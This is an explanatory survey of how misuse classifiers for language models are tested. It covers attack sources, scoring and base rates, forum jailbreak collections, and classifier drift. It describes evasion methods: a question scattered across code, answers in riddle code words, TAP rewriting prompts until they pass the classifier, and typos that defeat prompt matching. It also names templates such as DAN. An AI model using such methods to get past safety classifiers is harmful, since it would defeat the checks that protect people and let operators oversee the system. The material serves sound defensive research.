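# Testing misuse classifiers on real-world attacks

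## Misuse classifiers, the attacks used to test them, and how the results are scored

A misuse classifier is a program that labels a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation with an AI system as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models use these classifiers to catch people seeking help with a crime or a weapon, and to catch hidden instructions that would make a system act against its user's interests. Developers also train the models to refuse harmful requests, but that training can fail, so the classifier provides a further safeguard outside the model. Papers also use the terms "detector", "guardrail", "filter" and "monitor" with much the same meaning.

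Developers test a misuse classifier by running it on a collection of attacks and counting how many it flags. Usually these are lab-constructed attacks, which researchers wrote or generated with a program. Harvested attacks are ones that people outside the study made for their own purposes and researchers later collected. Members of the public have different goals than researchers, word their requests differently, and change their methods when something stops working, so a classifier that does well on lab-constructed attacks may do worse in use. Finding out whether it does, and by how much, requires comparing its results on lab-constructed and harvested attacks.

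### Where a classifier sits

The simplest arrangement is a classifier that reads the user's prompt before the model does. Another classifier can read the model's reply before the user sees it. Attackers have exploited the fact that each classifier sees only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two tricks that got past such a pair at the AI company Anthropic. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across a computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it, so that the prompt classifier sees only fragments. An attacker can also ask for the answer in code words. In the paper's example, a riddle about "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" draws out a method for making hydrochloric acid, and the reply looks harmless without the riddle. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply as the model produces it, together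 with the prompt. OpenAI says similar checks run during conversations with its GPT-Live-1 voice models and can interrupt a reply or end the call.

A flag can trigger further review instead of a refusal. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and determines whether to refuse. Other operators may send flagged conversations to human reviewers.

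### Jailbreaks, plain requests and prompt injections

In a plain harmful request, the user asks outright for something harmful, such as instructions for making a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. It often combines a reusable part, called the exploit, with a harmful request, called the payload. The exploit might be a role-play in which the model has no rules.

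A prompt injection usually comes from somebody other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI system that reads the material may carry them out, for instance by forwarding the user's mail to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It also recognises a direct form, in which users type instructions that override those of the application's designer, and it treats jailbreaks as attacks by the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The difference matters because a classifier that looks for dangerous subject matter will find nothing wrong with an injected instruction such as "forward this email".

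Classifiers can be good at detecting one kind of attack and very poor at detecting another. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests that the AI safety centre CeSIA ran in early 2025 on classifiers then on the market. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, flagged none of the undisguised requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Most of the specialised products flagged a harmful question inside a familiar jailbreak template, but they also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe inside the same template, because they were detecting the template rather than the harmful content. The test was hard for products designed only to spot jailbreaks or injections, and newer versions may do better. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found the opposite weakness in the classifiers it examined, which detected significantly fewer harmful requests when jailbreaks disguised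 them.

### Where the test attacks come from

Attacks that researchers write by hand are the closest to laboratory conditions. Researchers design them to cover known techniques or a list of forbidden subjects, with clear labels, and leave out whatever they did not think of. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap by sorting attacks from 932 papers into a grid of 24 cells, according to the attacker's goal and the defence the attack gets around. Three leading benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six of the cells. None includes an attack meant to disrupt a service, although researchers have published such attacks. The grid also comes from research papers, so it cannot show what else the public tries.

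Programs can generate many attacks from a small set of requests. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) offers 114,000 jailbreaks, made by applying 912 strategies to 125 starting requests. In another method, one language model writes attacks, a second answers them and a third judges the answers, and the process repeats until an attack works. Researchers use these methods to produce attacks in volume, or to find the most effective attack on a particular target. The volume can mislead, because the 114,000 prompts vary a great deal in their exploits but very little in their payloads. The data doesn't represent users who want something outside the 125 requests.

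Contests and bug bounties bring in outsiders to attack a system for a prize, a fee or a reputation. Participants devise their own attacks, but the organiser picks the target and usually the questions, and hardly any participants need the answers. In the contest behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or fiction, and some entrants succeeded by asking directly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government institutes and academic papers, and 19 of them rely on ciphers. The paper selected jailbreaks for breadth and did not count how common each type is, so the number of ciphers is better evidence of what experts can do than of what people usually do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws on published research, practitioner reports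 and community submissions, and does not disclose which attacks it uses.

People also post jailbreaks for one another on forums and chat servers, to share a discovery or show it off. These posts contain the exploit in its author's own words, often with a blank for the harmful request. A collection of them omits jailbreaks that people keep to themselves, and it doesn't show how many people used each posted jailbreak or for what.

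Conversation logs record what users typed into a working system. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information about equally often, and one was writing a book with a gory scene. These are self-reports, and the question was broad, but they suggest that a log will contain many jailbreaks by people who mean no harm.

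A log also has to be sorted before it can serve as a test. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combined public chat logs with records from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON. A manual check of the contest records, and of conversations that users had shared on the site ShareGPT, found that most were not jailbreak attempts. The study then picked out attempts with an automatic toxicity score, which can miss a politely worded request for a dangerous recipe. Public logs are also limited because they come from a few services, and from people who agreed to share their conversations or chose to post them, and anyone planning a serious crime has reason to avoid both those services and sharing.

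Incident reports describe attacks least like those made in a laboratory. A company or an investigator writes one after discovering misuse, so the attacker had a real aim and often some success. The reports cover only misuse that somebody noticed, and many describe the attack without including the prompts, so they provide little text for testing a classifier.

### What the scores measure

Most classifiers give each input a number and flag it when the number exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and it depends on the base rate, the share of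 all inputs that are attacks.

Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC can make a classifier look better than it is. For example, if 1% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUC is 0.99, yet any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags that entire 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the true-positive rate for each family of attacks under a strict limit on false positives, along with the false-positive rate on traffic like the deployed system's.

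### A laboratory test of jailbreaks against classifiers

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tested six classifiers against ten published jailbreak methods. The researchers merged five existing collections of requests, removed those that overlapped in meaning, and kept 417 harmful ones in ten categories. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The researchers then used the jailbreak methods to disguise the harmful requests and sent them to seven language models. For each attempt, they recorded whether the classifier flagged the prompt, whether it flagged the reply, and whether GPT-4 judged the attack successful.

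Nearly every attack method was caught by at least one classifier. One of the methods, TAP, has a language model rewrite a prompt repeatedly until the target model complies. Without a classifier, it succeeded in 98% of attempts against Mistral-7B. In the final version of the study, from July 2026, Xin and colleagues report that 28% of TAP's attempts on that model escaped OpenAI's moderation classifier at both stages, 8% escaped Meta's LlamaGuard and 55% escaped InjecGuard. Only 1% escaped o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a classifier. They conclude that earlier papers may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

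The study also ran the classifiers on requests without any jailbreak, half of them harmful.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard caught almost every jailbreak in the study, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its catches don't show that it can tell the two apart. The main result doesn't depend on PromptGuard, since no combination of jailbreak method and target model got more than 9% of its attempts past o3. But o3 also flagged one in seven of the harmless requests, which would be a drawback in use.

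### How rare attacks change the result

A classifier that is precise on a balanced test set can be imprecise in deployment, where harmful and harmless requests do not arrive in equal numbers. If 100 of a service's million conversations are attacks, a classifier that flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, and a reviewer would open about 112 flagged conversations for each real attack found. On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless conversations, the same classifier would raise 90 true alarms and one false one, a precision of about 99%.

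The general formula, with π for the base rate, is:

precision = (π × true-positive rate) / (π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Two changes to the example show what a worse score does in practice.

| | True alarms | Missed attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| Recall falls to 70% | 70 | 30 | 9,999 | 0.70% |
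| False-positive rate doubles to 2% | 90 | 10 | 19,998 | 0.45% |

The fall in recall triples the number of missed attacks but reduces total alarms only from 10,089 to 10,069, so staff who watch the alarm queue would hardly notice it. A doubled false-positive rate would be obvious to them at once because it doubles their work, even though no more attacks are missed. The operator may then raise the threshold to shorten the queue, which would lower recall. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless conversation in 11,000.

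Published tests rarely use base rates close to this low. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of classifiers that look for hijacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Tests of jailbreak classifiers can also contain a large share of attacks: they are 41.7% of the 14,038 conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). Abbasi and colleagues calculated how one of their own classifiers, with a respectable AUC of 0.879, would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks, which is still 200 times the base rate in the example above. Its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one.

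Operators seldom know their base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against faked audio and video, recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates. The same advice suits misuse classifiers.

### Why a laboratory score may not hold

The arithmetic so far assumes that the true-positive and false-positive rates measured in the laboratory still apply once the classifier is in use. The rates may differ, and which test is needed depends on why they differ.

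One cause is that the attacks differ. Lab-constructed attacks can contain traces of how they were made that no outsider's attack would have. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed strings of text occur in 99.6% of the runs in which the agent was hijacked and in none of the harmless runs. A rule that looks only for those strings reaches an AUC of 0.998, but an attacker can evade it by wording the injection differently. None of the classifiers they trained on another benchmark, AgentDrift, did better than chance on AgentDojo. Harvested attacks also become outdated, because what people try changes over the months.

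The harmless traffic may differ too, and a classifier's false-positive rate depends on it. PromptGuard flagged all of the harmless prompts in the study by Xin and colleagues, while *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% for a classifier of that name on a different harmless set. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 5% in the first study and 2.2% in the second. Different versions and settings may explain part of these gaps, but a harmless question about the history of bombs is also much easier to mistake for an attack than a request for a cover letter. With the classifier and threshold held fixed, Abbasi and colleagues found that 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs were flagged, compared with 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. An operator who sets a threshold using one kind of harmless text can therefore get a very different number of alarms on another.

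Adaptive attackers change the attack in response to the classifier. Xin and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using TAP to attack Mistral-7B protected by OpenAI's moderation classifier. When TAP stopped as soon as the judge rated an attack successful, 28.4% of its attacks also got past the classifier. When it kept rewriting until the reply passed the classifier as well, the figure rose to 88.3%, and the average number of rounds went from 2.0 to 3.4. With no classifier, TAP succeeded 97.6% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in prompt injection, where defences that let few fixed attacks through allowed up to 50% of adaptive ones. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included an adaptive attacker.

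NIST warns that evaluations may understate what people with more time, resources or luck can achieve. Evaluations can also overstate what people will achieve. TAP keeps rewriting a prompt after failed attempts, while many of the people Grosse and Ebert surveyed only wanted some fun. A classifier that fails after a program has rewritten a prompt three or four times may still stop a curious user who gives up after one rewrite.

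## Jailbreak prompts collected from online forums

People who want to try a jailbreak can usually copy one that someone else has posted online. Researchers have used these posted prompts as attacks since 2023, often taking them from a collection called JailbreakHub. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the collection for *Do Anything Now*, which studies who shared jailbreaks, how the prompts spread and whether they worked. The title refers to DAN, an early jailbreak that tells ChatGPT to play a character who can "do anything now" and need not follow OpenAI's rules.

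### How a post came to count as a jailbreak

The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of the prompts, or 9.3%, as jailbreaks.

Most of these labels started from how users had categorized or described their prompts. On Reddit and Discord, the researchers looked for posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", treated everything in the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a candidate, and then reviewed the prompts they had extracted. They counted a prompt from the website FlowGPT as a jailbreak if it had the "jailbreak" tag, and one from AIPRM, another site, if the word appeared in its title, description or text. They labeled the remaining prompts "regular".

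As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 means complete agreement. But kappa only measures how much the three agreed with one another, so it could be high even if they all thought a tag was wrong.

### The 2023 classifier tests

The researchers had GPT-4 write questions to combine with the posted jailbreaks, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They then grouped the jailbreaks into families with similar wording, took five from each of the 11 largest families, and asked every question five times with each of these 55 jailbreaks. The resulting 107,250 attacks were only partly collected from forums, because GPT-4 had written the questions.

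GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41% of the questions when asked directly and 68.5% with a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues then added three classifiers, one at a time.

| Classifier added to GPT-3.5 | Attacks that succeeded, average jailbreak | Attacks that succeeded, most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| OpenChatKit moderation model | 65.5% | 96.3% |
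| NeMo Guardrails | 66.6% | 97.0% |

OpenAI's classifier, the best of the three, stopped about 13% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Shen and colleagues suspected that the classifiers' training data was too narrow. The choice of questions probably contributed too. OpenAI's classifier covered 11 kinds of content, such as hate and violence, while the researchers also counted political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice as forbidden. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions without any jailbreak. The classifier lowered the average success rate most on questions about physical harm, by 19 percentage points, and hate speech, by 15. The 13% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much dangerous help the classifier would have caught.

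The attacks became outdated within months. The same 55 jailbreaks succeeded only 10.3% of the time against the version of GPT-3.5 released in November 2023. That version refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came inside a blocked jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. The safeguard was easy to get around. Adding typos to 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreak raised its success rate from 48% to 86%. A classifier that recognises posted prompts in this way could get a perfect score on a forum collection and still miss the same prompts with spelling mistakes.

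### Newer classifiers on the same prompts

Some later classifiers catch nearly all of these attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences with its own benchmark, ran 1,000 randomly chosen JailbreakHub attacks through classifiers that read the user's prompt. Prompt Guard flagged all of them, GuardReasoner 99% and WildGuard 97%. The original Llama Guard, from 2023, flagged 44%. Prompt Guard had flagged every harmless prompt in the study by Xin and colleagues, but it did not flag everything in *SoK*, where it missed at least 94% of the attacks from several laboratory methods.

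The results are less impressive for classifiers that look for harmful content. *GuardrailAgent* tested two well-known forum templates from 2023, AIM and Developer Mode. In November 2026, attacks built on them still got past OpenAI's moderation classifier and Llama Guard 4 about half the time. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 flagged 94% of 376 attacks, while OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 7%. However, at most 97 of those attacks came from forum collections, so the gap may be due mainly to the others.

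High scores on JailbreakHub are hard to interpret because the prompts have been public for years and developers have used them as training data. The attacks have also become much less effective. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model protected by the classifiers in *SoK*, gave a fully harmful answer to only 7.8% of the JailbreakHub attacks without a classifier. More recent posts don't seem to work much better. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8% for newer community jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates measure the models' own resistance, so they don't show how well a classifier would perform on the same prompts.

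### An audit of the labels

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted to train and test classifiers on JailbreakHub but found its labels inadequate. They noted that Shen and colleagues had not designed the collection for this purpose. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks, and they searched these for "universal" jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request. They removed some that weren't universal with keyword searches and sorted most of the remaining entries by hand.

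| What the entry contained | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reusable exploit without a payload | 866 |
| Reusable exploit with a payload | 72 |
| Single-purpose role-play from FlowGPT | 1,036 |
| Anything else | 700 |

The last row includes other single-purpose jailbreaks, harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a prompt. The two kinds of reusable exploit add up to 938, although the paper's text gives the total as 900.

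Many of the rejected entries were jailbreaks in the ordinary sense. The role-plays were mostly long stories meant to get explicit content from a model, and Piet and colleagues excluded them because nobody could attach a different request to them. The audit also covered more material than the original study, so its proportions can't be applied directly to the original 1,405 prompts. It removed more than twice as many FlowGPT role-plays as the 405 FlowGPT jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had counted. The audit's proportions also don't affect the 2023 classifier tests, which used selected prompts and gave each one a payload.

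They matter a great deal to anyone who takes the whole collection and counts every unflagged entry as a missed attack. Suppose an operator wants to catch reusable jailbreaks. The measured miss rate is then:

measured miss rate = s × m + (1 − s) × p

In this formula, s is the share of entries that really are reusable jailbreaks, m is the share of those that the classifier misses, and p is the share of all other entries that it lets through. In the audited data, s is 938 out of 2,674, or 35%. Two invented classifiers show what can happen:

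| | Reusable jailbreaks missed (of 938) | Other entries let through (of 1,736) | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 47 (5%) | 1,042 (60%) | 41% |
| Classifier B | 188 (20%) | 87 (5%) | 10% |

Classifier B misses four times as many of the relevant attacks as classifier A, but A's measured miss rate is four times as high as B's. An operator who relied on the measured rate would wrongly pick B. If the operator also wanted to block explicit role-play, many of A's extra misses would be real misses, so the labels have to match what the operator wants the classifier to catch.

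Of the 938 reusable jailbreaks, 92% contain no harmful request, which also distorts the result. A classifier that looks for dangerous subject matter may pass these prompts but flag the finished attack once someone adds a request. Piet and colleagues therefore added a harmful request to each jailbreak before using the prompts to test how a classifier's accuracy changes over time.

### New attacks made from users' tactics

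Chat logs can supply both the jailbreak and the request it was used for. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the prompt or the reply. They gave those prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced replies LlamaGuard classified as harmful. This selection introduces verification bias, the error that arises when researchers check only inputs that a classifier has already flagged. The collection excludes attacks that OpenAI's classifier missed in the original conversation and attacks whose new replies LlamaGuard missed.

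The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the full set, separated each request from the tactics that disguised it, and named any new tactics it found. It recorded about 105,000 instances of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 clusters of similar tactics. The most common was a fictitious scenario, at 15.5%, followed by giving the model a personality, at 8.8%. A typical prompt combined about six tactics. The same analysis of 666 jailbreaks from the "Do Anything Now" collection produced 510 clusters. The sample from the chat logs was 25 times as large, so the difference doesn't prove that the chat users were more inventive.

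The method, called WildTeaming, uses these tactics to make new attacks. A language model rewrites a direct harmful request using a random selection of tactics, and two filters then discard results that are off topic or too mild. Jiang and colleagues used two to seven tactics per prompt to produce 82,728 harmful jailbreaks for WildJailbreak, a dataset for safety training. The dataset also contains 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which help show whether a classifier or model is reacting only to the form of a prompt. GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests.

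The attacks in WildJailbreak are better described as lab-constructed than collected. Users invented the tactics, but language models wrote the prompts, the tactics were combined at random, and nobody involved wanted the answers. Jiang and colleagues call the dataset synthetic. *GuardrailAgent* nevertheless calls it "in-the-wild", and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) uses it as a dedicated test of jailbreak detection. Readers could easily mistake such results for results on real users' attacks.

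For some classifiers the difference is large. *GuardrailAgent* gives the share of attacks caught at either the prompt or the reply, except for PromptGuard, which reads only prompts:

| Classifier | AIM (forum template) | Developer Mode (forum template) | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| OpenAI moderation | 55% | 40% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49% | 65% | 54% |
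| GuardrailAgent | 100% | 100% | 88% |

PromptGuard caught every attack that used a fixed forum template and fewer than half of those that combined tactics at random. The two classifiers that look for harmful content did about equally badly on both. Neither test gives PromptGuard's true-positive rate on real users, because two famous templates are too narrow a sample and random combinations don't occur as often as the combinations people choose. WildJailbreak is more useful for finding which tactics a classifier fails to recognise.

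### What forum collections leave out

Forum prompts may be a fair substitute for what users type in terms of complexity. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The larger problem is that the prompts people choose to post may not be representative of the ones users type.

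AI companies are likely to notice a prompt that spreads widely. After OpenAI's update in November 2023, none of the 55 jailbreaks from the large families succeeded more than 48% of the time. Shen and colleagues also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families, and three still succeeded more than 80% of the time. A test built mainly from famous jailbreaks can therefore leave out the ones that still work.

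Some of the posted jailbreaks probably never worked. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% did so only once, and commenters often discussed whether the prompts worked at all. The test counts a failed prompt that nobody copied the same as a jailbreak with thousands of users, even though missing the failed prompt would do almost no harm.

Some groups keep their jailbreaks private. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord messages asking members not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers found these servers through a public directory, so groups that don't advertise would not appear in their data.

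People who want one particular thing have even less reason to post, because they can write a prompt that works only for their own request. Piet and colleagues left out single-purpose jailbreaks partly because they believed that most jailbreaks seen so far were universal. That may be true, but universal jailbreaks are the ones people share, so they would dominate forum collections even if most private attempts were single-purpose. Piet and colleagues also left out jailbreaks that take several turns, and Jiang and colleagues used only single exchanges. Someone who splits a harmful project into a series of ordinary-looking questions may never write a prompt that anyone would recognise as a jailbreak.

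## A jailbreak classifier tested on nine months of later attacks

Posted jailbreaks have dates, so researchers can train a classifier on early ones and test it on later ones. More often, they split all the attacks at random. The classifier then trains on examples of attacks that would have been new to it in real use, so the test reveals little about drift, a change over time in the data a classifier receives.

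*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 to measure how the split between training and test data affects the results of Drebin, a well-known malware classifier. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from later years. The paper recommends three rules for such tests: the training data must be older than the test data, malicious and harmless examples must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malicious examples.

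Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to run this kind of test on jailbreaks. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

### Reconstructing ten months of attacks

Testing on the traffic of a company like OpenAI would have been more accurate, but privacy restrictions ruled that out. Piet and colleagues instead simulated what users might have typed each day. About 3,000 of their jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. They proceeded as follows:

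1. They collected 188 archived snapshots of the site, with vote counts, from the Internet Archive.
2. They removed exploits that needed several turns or had no blank for a harmful request, which left 76.
3. They estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day, interpolating between snapshots. They treated the day when an exploit peaked as the day it appeared, and ignored its earlier votes.
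4. For each day they drew ten exploits at random. Half of the draws, on average, represented novices, who choose in proportion to net votes. The other half represented experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast an exploit is gaining votes.
5. They filled the blank in each exploit with a different harmful request from existing collections.

Suppose that exploit A has 300 net votes and is gaining one a day, while exploit B has 100 and is gaining nine. A novice picks A 75% of the time, and an experienced user picks B 90% of the time. If novices and experienced users each make half the draws, B gets 57.5% of them even though A has three times as many votes.

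The other 900 or so jailbreaks are the reusable exploits that survived the audit of JailbreakHub. The harmless prompts are real user prompts from the same months, taken from the chat log WildChat. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers had the language model Mistral answer each prompt, ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the replies, and read the 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged, finding 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak whose reply the moderation classifier did not flag is still in the harmless set. This could affect the strictest results, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only about 20 flags among the 19,650 harmless prompts.

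The exploits in the dataset are real, but their daily frequency and most of the payloads are simulated. The votes show what visitors to one website liked, which may differ from what people used. Starting each exploit at its peak may also introduce it well after people had begun using it. The harmful requests come from the same collections throughout, so the test cannot detect any change in what people ask for. The dataset is also repetitive, with 74 of the 76 exploits drawn and each of those appearing about 40 times on average with different requests.

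### How much the classifier missed as it aged

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, as a classifier on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They averaged these rates over 28-day windows containing about 360 attacks on average, so the number of missed attacks per window rose from roughly one to 20. Because the same exploits recur, a few popular new ones could account for most of the increase.

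The classifier's performance declined much less at a looser threshold, which allowed ten times as many false alarms. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, it missed 2.5% of attacks in the last month, compared with 2.0% over the whole test.

The averages for all the methods were:

| Method | Missed at a 1% false-positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 13.1% | – |
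| Classifier trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Same classifier, retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Same classifier, retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Active monitoring | 4.1% of attacks that drew a harmful reply | – |

PromptGuard flagged all 1,000 JailbreakHub attacks in the *SoK* survey. This test limited false alarms, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. The comparison also favours the other classifiers in the table, because they were trained on a month of attacks from the same sources, with requests from the same collections. A classifier that an operator installs from elsewhere would probably lack such closely matched training, as PromptGuard did.

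The gap between the fixed and the retrained classifier is clearer at a 0.1% false-positive rate than at 1%. Piet and colleagues repeated the main experiment ten times and report an uncertainty of plus or minus two percentage points for the fixed classifier. The retrained classifier's result falls within that range at the 1% rate but outside it at 0.1%.

Other evidence also suggests that public jailbreaks changed slowly in this period. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed roughly constant. The toxicity of the replies fell in June 2023, which the study attributes to updates to OpenAI's models. But complexity is a crude guide to drift, because someone can reword an exploit enough to fool a classifier without making it more complex.

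### Retraining a classifier on its own labels

The usual remedy for drift is to have people label recent prompts and retrain the classifier on them, but doing this every week is expensive. In self-training, people label only the first month of data. Each week after that, the current classifier labels all the new prompts. The system adds them to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trains a new classifier on everything collected so far. The new classifier then classifies the following week's prompts.

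*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) explains how a classifier can learn from its own answers. Suppose a classifier's boundary separates two groups of examples and lies some distance, called the margin, from the nearest ones. If the examples move by less than the margin, the old classifier still labels most of them correctly. A new classifier trained on those labels can then place its boundary in the middle of the new gap, and the process can repeat after the next small move. If the examples move too far in one step, many of the labels are wrong and the new classifier learns the mistakes.

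They demonstrated this with a classifier that predicts whether the pupil in an American high school portrait is male or female. Trained on photos from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training step by step through the decades in between raised it to 84%.

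The paper also gives a limit on how large the error can become. Leaving out a term for limited data, the loss after T rounds is at most:

β^(T+1) × initial loss, where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

Here ρ is the furthest that examples move between rounds and 1/R is the margin, so ρR is the movement as a fraction of the margin. Even if the examples don't move, β is 2, so over about 40 weekly rounds the limit grows to about two trillion times the initial loss, which is too large to guarantee anything. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the error does grow exponentially. The proof covers simple linear classifiers that train only on the newest data, whereas the jailbreak classifier also kept training on the human-labelled data from its first month, which probably helped to stop errors from building up.

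Self-training works only if new exploits resemble old ones, even when change is slow. Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training didn't help when they mixed in a growing share of photos from the final period. A new jailbreak can spread the same way, appearing complete on one day and then gaining users. If the classifier labels it harmless, every copy goes into the training data with that label, however slowly the number of copies grows.

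In 2023 people often copied and adapted one another's jailbreak prompts. Piet and colleagues found that the phrase "if you have understood" appeared near the end of many popular exploits. They also found that the classifier's lowest confidence in any jailbreak each day declined gradually over the months. This supports their explanation better than the error rates alone, because it shows that new exploits were getting closer to the classifier's decision boundary before they crossed it.

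Less favourable set-ups removed the benefit. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
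| One month, weekly, using only the least certain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | – |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, training only a final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

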